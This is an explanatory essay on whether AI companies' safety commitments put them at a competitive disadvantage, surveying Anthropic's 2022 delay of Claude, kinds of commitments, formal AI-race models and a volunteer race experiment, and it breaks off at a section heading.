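# Whether AI Safety Commitments Are Competitive Handicaps, and What Changes Minds About It

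## What safety commitments are and how they could help or hurt a competitor

A safety commitment is a stated limit, meant to reduce harm, on how a company, an army or a government will build, release, sell or use a technology. An AI company may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. An army may promise to spare prisoners, and a government may forbid its firms to sell certain chips abroad. Many executives, officers and officials believe that accepting a limit alone is a competitive handicap, meaning that it weakens their position relative to their rivals. Others answer that restraint wins customers, recruits or allies, and can leave the restrained party ahead.

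Suppose two companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. One promises to hold back its next model until the safeguards are ready, and the other makes no promises. Whether the first company has hurt itself depends on how long the delay lasts, whether the other company has anything comparable to sell in the meantime, whether customers who leave would come back, and whether anybody values the promise.

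In the summer of 2022, Anthropic, then a startup of roughly 50 people, finished training its chatbot Claude and kept it in internal safety testing, Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*. About three months later, its rival OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Perrigo writes that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it "very commercially expensive" in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). But Perrigo adds that many people in AI safety took it as a signal that Anthropic put safety above money, and found Amodei more credible as a result.

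Four people later told Reuters, in a story Daily Sabah ran as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to order his company to produce its own in two weeks. By the same account, Anthropic spent about three years catching up, then took a lead in coding tools in late 2025 that OpenAI had to chase. The episode therefore involved a large competitive setback, a gain in reputation and a rival's reaction, and nobody can test what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude first in 2022. Strictly, holding Claude back was a decision and not yet a commitment, since Anthropic spoke of it only afterwards.

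### Unilateral, conditional and common

A unilateral commitment, such as "We will not release a model that fails our tests, even if our competitors release one," binds the company that makes it regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, separates the plans the company expects to carry out "regardless of what any other company does" from those it will not promise to follow alone.

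A conditional commitment holds only while rivals do the same, or while some other stated condition is met. An example would be "We will pause training for as long as our competitors verifiably pause too." AI Lab Watch, a site that scores AI companies on safety, recommends such promises for steps that would be good if every frontier company took them but ineffective and damaging to the company if only one did. It also recommends that the company explain how the others could give it the assurance it needs. Anthropic came close to such a promise in *When AI builds itself*, but it wrote only that it would "expect" to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so, which is weaker than promising to.

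Some commitments are conditional on what a company's own models can do rather than on what rivals do. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a scheme in which a company names a "tripwire" capability, such as expertise in weapons of mass destruction, and promises added protections once a model has it. This spares the company expensive precautions for harmless models. But once a model crosses the tripwire, the company is as vulnerable to competitors as it would be under any unilateral commitment.

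A common rule is a limit that binds every competitor, such as a ban on releasing any model that fails a regulator's tests. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, discusses a statute that would require all frontier developers to stop work when their models crossed specified capability thresholds. He prefers it to a private pact because American antitrust law may prohibit competitors from agreeing among themselves to withhold products. Even an expensive common rule handicaps nobody if it burdens all competitors equally, but often it does not. A fixed compliance bill weighs more on a small firm than on a large one, and an American statute does not bind a Chinese developer.

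The wording of a commitment is also a poor guide to whether its maker keeps it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring its risks below thresholds they were to set. Eight of the twenty had still not published the safety frameworks they promised there, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A limit that a company ignores does not hold it back, so such a limit is not proof that restraint does little competitive harm.

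### Costs and gains

The most obvious way safety commitments can hurt a company is by slowing it down. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that if a company could have spent its safety budget on building faster, careful development must take longer and cost more than careless development. Delay hurts most when being first brings an advantage. The first company can make it hard for customers to switch to a competitor, and it can secure chips, data and researchers before they become scarce.

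Safety work also uses computing power, because tests and the filters that screen a model's answers run on chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. People in the field use the term "alignment tax" for the total loss of performance, speed or money from making an AI system safer. Users notice some of this loss, such as when a filter that blocks instructions for growing a pathogen also turns away some honest biologists. Askell and colleagues give the simpler example of a self-driving car with a speed limit, which is safer but slower.

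A company can also lose revenue by refusing to build certain products, such as some kinds of facial recognition, or to serve particular customers. If it promises to publish its test results, its rivals learn what its models can do and how it guards them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that companies may keep quiet about some safeguards for this reason.

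How much this matters depends on what a company gains by being early, and Askell and colleagues concede that in AI the gain may be small. A company that enters late can build on the leader's research, see what customers want, and wait until regulation has settled. Askell and colleagues describe their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage.

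Safety commitments can also help a competitor, because a system that reliably does what its buyer expects is a better product. Fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits, less damage to the company's reputation and less cause for harsh regulation. In a footnote, Williams and colleagues add a "trust premium" that may bring customers, partners and talented staff, some protection for the company's reputation if an incident occurs, and more say over later rules. There is some precedent for this influence over rules. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that companies' own safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Similarly, allies may share more with a government whose limits they trust.

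But buyers can reward only the safety they can see. Airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and AI companies' customers are in much the same position. Buyers also do not bear all the harm. Askell and colleagues cite a recall of cars with faulty brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as buyers. The incentive to invest in safety also depends on the kind of accident. Preventing ordinary accidents generally gives a company a competitive advantage, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that companies will spend considerably on it under fierce competition. Preventing catastrophes gives no reliable advantage, because they are rare and highly uncertain. If any safety commitments are handicaps, they are most likely the ones meant to prevent catastrophes, which are also the ones frontier companies argue about most.

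The sacrifices a safety commitment requires can also help a company earn trust, and a commitment that requires none might earn very little. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes "costly signals" as pledges whose maker will suffer political, reputational or financial losses if it backs down. Outsiders have little reason to believe a promise that its maker can break without losing anything. By the same logic, the money Anthropic gave up in 2022 helped make its caution believable.

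### Three claims that people run together

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of AI governance, gives the usual argument that safety spending is a cost rivals can undercut, which puts pressure on voluntary commitments to erode. The argument combines three claims: safety costs money, rivals gain when one company spends it, and decision-makers weaken their commitments because they believe they will lose ground. The third claim is unstated. A commitment can be costly without helping any rival, and executives can believe that it helps rivals when it does not.

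The burden a safety commitment places on a company, if any, can be measured in days of delay, chips used, the share of requests refused, and contracts declined.

It is harder to establish whether rivals gain, because that requires knowing what would have happened if the same company had made no commitment. Suppose a company delays a model for three months and forgoes $300 million in sales. If its rival has nothing comparable to offer until the fourth month, most customers wait and the rival gains little. If the rival launches in the first week and customers settle on its product, the company may lose its place in the market for years. The company's accounts for the quarter might look the same in both cases, but the commitment is a competitive handicap only in the second.

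Surveys, interviews, internal documents and conduct under pressure are evidence of what decision-makers believe. Public statements are weaker evidence, since a company that dislikes a limit for other reasons has a motive to blame its competitors. Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint pause. Some readers took this for lip service, according to *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

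A belief of this kind can change what companies do even when it is false. Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as a situation in which all would be better off cooperating but each party "believes it is in their interest to defect". They adapted an older definition, in which defecting is in each party's interest whatever the others do, to depend instead on what each party expects the others to do. An expectation is then enough to start a race. Suppose company A expects company B to skip its tests, so A skips its own. B had meant to test, but gives up the plan when it sees A's early release. B's decision then seems to confirm A's expectation. The Reuters account of 2022 is somewhat similar, in that a rumour made OpenAI hurry while Anthropic was in fact holding its chatbot back. NDTV dates Claude's launch to March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's.

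Companies can easily misjudge their rivals, and some of these mistakes make a rival look more dangerous and less careful than it is. Williams and colleagues point out that a company must often judge a competitor's model from press releases, which can exaggerate what the model does, and from the model's behaviour, which may not reveal all its safeguards.

Companies can also be too optimistic about the commercial value of safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" is to show that safer technology makes more money. That bet underlies the hope for a race to the top, in which rivals copy one another's safety practices because customers, recruits or the public reward them. A company could sincerely believe this and still find that few customers will pay for the added safety.

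### Three contests

The word "rival" covers several relationships. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies issued a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the statement's warning that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Companies and countries feel a similar pressure, but they compete for different things and under different conditions.

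Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and a legislature can bind all the companies within its borders. States compete for power and security, but no legislature sits above them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and policymakers fear a slowdown by the United States alone would give China the lead in AI. Suppliers competing for a military customer face a single buyer, who writes the terms and may regard a limit on use as a defect in the product.

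The same limit can therefore hurt a competitor in one contest and help it in another. An export control, a state's legal limit on selling certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, takes sales away from that state's own chip makers to slow a rival state. Savine describes in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* how OpenAI took a Pentagon contract after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. That was a loss for Anthropic in the contest among military suppliers. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that Anthropic has used its red lines on military use to build a reputation that strengthens its position in the market, which can be true despite that loss.

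A limit on release can also reduce a company's sales while making countries safer. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at cyberattacks, and gave access only to selected technology partners. The stated aim, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, was to give defenders a head start before less careful actors had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else. If the plan worked, the countries whose software those partners maintain became harder to attack.

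### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers use formal models of races to work out what follows from particular assumptions, such as that coming first is worth a great deal and each side knows how far along the other is. The models can't show whether real companies are in that position. Experimenters can find out what moves people's choices by changing one feature of a situation at a time, such as whether a rival has made the same promise, but their subjects are volunteers playing for small stakes, who may choose differently from generals or chief executives. Surveys show what people believe at a given date, whether or not those beliefs are true.

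The stakes in war are real, but armies that spare prisoners also tend to differ from other armies in their training, wealth and form of government, any of which may explain who wins. When a state drops a limit, historians can date the change and officials usually give a reason, but that reason may not be the true one. Limits that states quietly keep also attract less attention than those they abandon. Researchers can use sales figures to measure what exporters lost to export controls, but they can only estimate what the other country would have built without the controls.

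Researchers can measure fairly precisely how much time and computing power an AI system's safeguard takes and how many requests it turns away. The market's reward for safety is harder to measure because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cautions, spending on safety is hard to separate from improvements in the product. Company policies set out what firms say they would do if a competitor moved first, but only a real test shows whether they would do it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was such a test, with documents and money at stake, but it involved only one supplier and one buyer. The calls for a shared slowdown in 2026 are good evidence of how many people inside the AI companies think that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

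## Models of AI races: when restraint costs the one who restrains

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that spends heavily on safety risks falling behind its competitors. Theorists build formal models of races to work out when this would happen. They specify what the competitors want, what they know and what they can choose, and then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice.

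By that definition, competitors in equilibrium are already taking any precautions that would benefit them. Further unilateral restraint leaves a competitor worse off, or at best no better off, unless its rivals react. These models are therefore useful for finding out how large the loss is, who gains from it, and what would eliminate it, but they shouldn't be treated as a test of whether extra restraint causes a loss.

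### A race won by ability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that several later papers extend. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses its safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions), and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner builds an AI, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

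A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability μ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point on a ten-point ability scale, so skill decides most races, whereas if μ is 0.1, recklessness decides nearly all of them.

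Suppose that no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. All the teams then face the same problem and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
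- Winning is worth s to the team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win is worth es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εes/μ.
- In the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Cutting safety stops paying when the gain equals the loss, which gives es/μ = 1/n, or

s* = μ/(ne), with a maximum of 1.

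Armstrong and colleagues give this formula, and the probability of disaster is 1 − s*. More teams, more enmity, and a smaller role for skill each make the equilibrium more dangerous. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and cause a disaster four times out of five. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams both choose complete safety.

If two teams start at s = 0.5, with μ = 1 and e = 1, and one of them commits to s = 1, that team wins only when its ability is at least half a point higher than its rival's. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%. The chance of avoiding disaster rises only from 50% to about 56%, because the less careful team wins seven races out of eight. The careful team's expected payoff halves, from 0.25 to 0.125, while its rival's rises from 0.25 to about 0.44.

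This is a competitive handicap in the strict sense, because one team's commitment helps its rival, and it hardly makes the world safer. If a common rule instead moved both teams to s = 1, each would still win half the time, there would be no disasters, and each would expect a payoff of 0.5, twice what it gets from racing.

The size of the handicap also depends on how close the rivals are. If every team knows every other team's ability, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. When the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s minus Δ, which stops being worthwhile once s falls to Δ/e. A leader whose lead is at least e can therefore take every precaution and still win. In the two-team example, the average lead is a third of a point, so the average safety is also a third, and the risk of disaster is 67%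 instead of 50%. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own.

A smaller prize for winning also reduces the pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to give away a share of any enormous profits. Suppose that in the two-team example the pledge covers half the prize, and that the teams regard the donated money as 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formulas, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and both teams choose s = 0.8 instead of 0.5. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44, even though the winner gives away half its winnings. The pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed it, so signing first puts no one at a disadvantage.

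### When safety work also improves the product

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by a full unit, but some safety work also improves the product. To illustrate, suppose this improvement offsets a fraction k of the loss, so that a team's score is c − (1 − k)s. The same derivation then gives s* = μ/((1 − k)ne), capped at 1 as before. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety rises from 0.5 when k = 0 to two thirds when k = 0.25. When k = 0.5, both teams choose complete safety without any rule requiring it.

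The table shows what happens in this illustration if one team moves to s = 1 while its rival stays at 0.5. Before the move, the team wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25.

| k | Careful team's chance of winning | Chance of avoiding disaster | Careful team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 56% | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 64% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 60% | 80% | 0.60 |

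At k = 0.5 the careful team is still at a competitive handicap, winning 28% of the races to its rival's 72%. But its expected payoff is slightly higher than before, because the races it wins no longer end in disaster. The commitment is therefore worth making despite the handicap. The careful team pulls ahead of its rival only when k is greater than 1, meaning that safety work adds more to the product than it takes away.

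*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) treats the same question in a richer model. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so a system twice as good as its only rival wins two times out of three. A parameter, θ, sets how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance rises. A high θ means a heavy "safety tax", another name for the alignment tax, while a low or negative θ means little or no tax. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the tax may be small or absent in markets where a system must be safe to be considered good, such as self-driving cars.

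Whether cheaper chips make the race safer also depends on θ. With identical developers, a higher price for computing power reduces the risk of disaster only if θ is greater than α/β, where α measures how fast safety improves with computing power and β measures how fast performance does. Otherwise, a higher price makes disaster more likely, because developers cut back on safety by more than the lower performance offsets.

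Jensen and colleagues also consider what happens if a government or a cloud provider gives one developer cheaper computing power. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend freely on safety. But small subsidies often make the outcome more dangerous, even if they go to the developer that takes safety somewhat more seriously. An outsider who offsets only part of a careful company's handicap may therefore do harm.

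### Racers who copy whoever is winning

The teams in these models calculate their best choice. Real companies may instead imitate whatever has worked for others, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race on that assumption. Pairs of players develop an AI system in a number of steps. A SAFE player gives up some of its payoff at each step and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE player gives up nothing and moves at a higher speed, v, but if it plays UNSAFE at every step, it loses everything with probability p. Whoever finishes first takes a prize, and players who finish together share it. Players then tend to copy those with higher payoffs. Experimenters have since had volunteers play a game of this kind.

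When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. Two UNSAFE players finish v times as fast as two SAFE players, but each keeps its half of the prize only with probability 1 − p. As a group, then, the players do better with safety when v(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently when p > 1 − 1/v.

Which strategy players imitate depends on how well each does against both kinds of opponent. A SAFE player gets half the prize against another SAFE player and nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE player that escapes disaster gets the whole prize against a SAFE player and half against another UNSAFE one, and gets it sooner. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, an UNSAFE player earns on average 3v(1 − p) times as much as a SAFE one. Imitation therefore favours safety only when p > 1 − 1/(3v).

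If recklessness makes development one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the chance of disaster is above 78%, players become safe without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off safe, but they become reckless by copying the winners. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed only in this range, where safety benefits the group but puts the individual at a disadvantage. Below 33%, the group as a whole earns more by being reckless.

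In that last result, "the group" includes only the racers. Even in a variant where the harm spreads beyond the reckless player, it reaches only the other racers. An unsafe race can therefore be best for the average competitor and still terrible for everyone living near the accident.

Han and colleagues also include reciprocators, who start out SAFE and then copy the opponent's previous move. Adding them doesn't change either threshold in a short race. In a long race, where the income from each step matters more than the distant prize, SAFE players and reciprocators take over from reckless ones. Reciprocators do better than players who are always SAFE when outsiders rarely detect unsafe work, and worse when detection is common. So a conditional promise to match a rival's caution may do little in the races that companies describe as urgent.

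*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a stronger kind of conditional commitment. Before the race, two players may agree to develop safely, but the agreement holds only if both sign. A player that offers to sign but finds no partner races unsafely. If a signer cheats, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A partner that punishes a cheater also slows itself down, which tempts some players to sign and leave punishment to others. Players who refuse to sign can take risks without any penalty.

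Agreements with penalties for breach are meant to avoid punishing risk-taking where the racers as a group gain from it. A blanket penalty on unsafe work punishes it even there whenever a regulator misjudges the danger, which is easy to do with a new technology. Han and colleagues found that the agreements improved the outcome throughout the short race, and produced more safety than punishment alone where individual and group interests conflict. A signer isn't handicapped against players who refuse to sign, because it has no obligations to them. The result depends on someone being able to detect a breach and slow down the player responsible, and it is unclear who could do either when that player is a frontier AI company.

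### The prize and the shared danger

A company might go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals to a prize, or because it disregards the part of the danger that falls on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two causes in a model of three labs going through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any one lab ruins all three. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means more months spent with each dangerous model.

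Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay. Under a common rule that moves all three labs together, the threshold is 0.25% a month, which just offsets the loss from getting the benefits later. Here and below, the percentages measure accumulated hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. If each lab chooses for itself but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize, the threshold is 0.75%, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. If arriving earlier also improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, the threshold rises to 8.3%.

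In the main version of the model, the racing labs put half their computing power into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. That rule is close to a pause, since it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. A rule that could delay the finish by no more than 12 months would lower the chance only to 47% at best.

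The contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes the contest first, but only 39% if he first makes each lab count all the danger that its own research adds. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger is also more willing to take risks for a prize.

Gan then holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

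| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk if all labs kept to that share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One of three labs acting alone thus achieves a little less than a third of what a common rule would. Gan doesn't report what the lab gives up, but it can be calculated from his formulas. A lab that cuts research to 10% of its computing power finishes about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of the prize falls from 33% to about 19%. Yet its expected payoff hardly changes, because the lab and everyone else are more likely to survive. Its rivals' expected payoffs rise by about 40%. If the lab cuts research to 0.06%, its chance of the prize falls to about 1% and it loses about a fifth of its expected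 payoff, while its rivals' expected payoffs more than double.

In this model, moderate restraint barely reduces a company's value but still seriously handicaps it against rivals. A board that cares about the company's value might accept that, but a board that wants to be in front would refuse, as would investors who judge the company by its rank.

The rivals in the table slow down when one lab does, but rivals don't always do this. Gan shows that, for small changes near a level race, their response depends on how large the prize is compared with the business each lab keeps whoever wins. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times that business and speed up if it is worth less. His main case is exactly at the boundary. One reason a rival might slow down is that its odds are already good once a competitor holds back, so it gains less from going faster.

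*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of how rivals respond to restraint. In its model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at or above human level over a wide range of mental work, divide limited resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, reports that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A firm that could make such a commitment would therefore have a selfish reason to do so. The commitment must be credible because a rival that expects the firm to speed up again has no reason to slow down.

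Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the same resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the race continues even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm "whether they're in the market or not", so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn of disaster and build the technology anyway. It also gives firms a commercial reason to ask for common rules, which would free them from a race that none would leave on its own.

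Gan finds that openness removes both forces. If every lab publishes its capability research immediately, they all work from the same frontier. No lab can then get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger that it bears in full. The labs therefore slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without the rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which restores part of the race. Their publications also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

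An agreement that covers safety but not speed reduces the risk much less. In Gan's model, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, leaves the speed of the race unchanged because every lab still gains as much from getting ahead. Its audits could still reduce the risk if they led labs to devote more computing power to safety. But when Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule.

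None of these percentages is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research. He then set the strength of the contest so that the model's labs would race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong competition for a prize would have to be if the other assumptions were right, but it can't show that such competition drives real companies.

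The labs in the model also fix their research share at the start and can't adjust it when a rival pulls ahead. Their payoffs leave out revenue from customers, although a lab that does less research has more chips for serving them. Including that revenue might make restraint look like less of a handicap, at least until customers left for a better model.

### Rivals who can see each other and respond

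*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change how fast they develop their technology at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, which is slower than a firm's top speed of 1. There is no danger unless the leading firm's technology moves ahead of safety knowledge, at which point a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

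The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh measure by the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms cannot stay slow together permanently, because each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. If it is above (1 − g)α, an all-out race cannot last, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The safe interval is worth more to the leader than the ground it loses. Between these two thresholds, firms may settle into either racing or "pacing", in which they advance together no faster than safety knowledge does.

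In one of their examples, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again earns 0.3396 for each unit of its present profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout. Restraint that the rival ignores therefore lowers the leader's earnings by about 1.5%. If two firms start level and pace together, each earns 0.40 by the same formulas, which is 16% more than from racing. Both firms prefer this outcome, but neither can bring it about alone, and a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. This formalizes the point that a belief about rivals can sustain a race that nobody wants.

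Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm gives up less by waiting. Pacing is also easier to sustain when firms are more patient or the danger is greater. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as firms can race.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's work only after a delay, as when a company uses a model internally for months before releasing it. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead during the delay and keeps it even if the rival then races too. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing may survive only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having staff from an evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, work inside the company.

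This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information makes the race more dangerous, but the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how able their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once, so learning that the race is close can only tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see what their rivals are doing while there is still time to respond, and the fear of a response keeps them from cheating. Jensen and colleagues report a related finding from an earlier model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which making capabilities public reduces the risk except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

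### What the answer depends on

Whether restraint costs its maker anything, and how much, depends on a handful of assumptions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

These models all assume the size of the prize. Armstrong and colleagues represent it by enmity, and Gan sets it at half the combined value of the labs. In Gan's model, cutting that share to a quarter and holding the rest of the contest fixed means that racing labs put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. Market data could in principle show how long an early lead in AI lasts and what it earns, but none of the models uses such data.

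The distance between rivals is also an assumption. Armstrong and colleagues draw abilities at random, Gan gives all three labs the same technology, and several of Fudenberg and Koh's results start from a tie. Most of the handicap in these models disappears for a leader that no rival can catch during the delay. What rivals can see of each other is another assumption. Teams know everything or nothing about one another's abilities, or they learn of each other's work after a fixed lag.

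There are at least estimates of the shared danger, though they measure opinion. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10% for comparable outcomes. At 25%, removing the contest explains on average 44% of the gap between racing and coordination, instead of 65%. Below about 12%, the labs in Gan's model would race faster than he assumes even with no prize for leading. Companies that think the danger is small will therefore see little reason to slow down, even together. In a separate model by RAND, an American research institute, incentives similarly favour acceleration until coordination is based on common knowledge of the global risks.

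Armstrong and colleagues and Han and colleagues assume that safety slows the work, although of all the models' assumptions this is the easiest to test by measurement. Jensen and colleagues leave θ free to be positive or negative. They can cite many experiments on how performance grows with computing power, but far fewer on how safety does. The value of θ probably differs between safeguards, so a model that uses the same θ for all of them will be wrong about some.

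## Experiments and surveys: how people treat restraint when a rival may not share it

In formal models, racers either calculate their best choice or copy whoever is winning. People do neither reliably, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online to play a race like those Han and others had modelled. Survey experiments, in which researchers give groups different information and then ask them all the same question, reach more people but collect only opinions. Most are about war, where people have long asked whether to keep a rule that the other side may break.

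### A race between volunteers

Each participant played a company racing one rival to develop a technology. In every round the two chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each could see the other's previous move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. Unsafe moves also earned more points each round than Safe ones, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

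Each Unsafe move raised a player's chance of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. That chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so Unsafe moves added no risk for a player who was going to lose anyway.

Suppose that a race lasts exactly nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. From the rules, a player can expect to earn the following points:

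| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Choosing Unsafe in a single round puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the treatment with a 90% maximum risk, that one choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only 27 points when the maximum risk is 60% and 7 points when it is 90%, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. When the maximum risk is 10%, each can expect 61 points if both always choose Unsafe, slightly more than if both stay Safe.

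Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, especially in the 90% treatment. The data supported none of these predictions. The 60% and 90% treatments differed by only about 0.03 of a standard deviation. This may be because an occasional Unsafe move pays almost as well at 90% as at 60%, as the table shows.

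The researchers added the 10% treatment after the first players did not behave as the model had predicted. Players in that treatment were about a third of a standard deviation more reckless than the others, according to the paper's regressions and discussion, although one of its captions gives the opposite direction. These players joined in a second wave of recruitment, so they may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the risk.

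### What a rival's last move predicts

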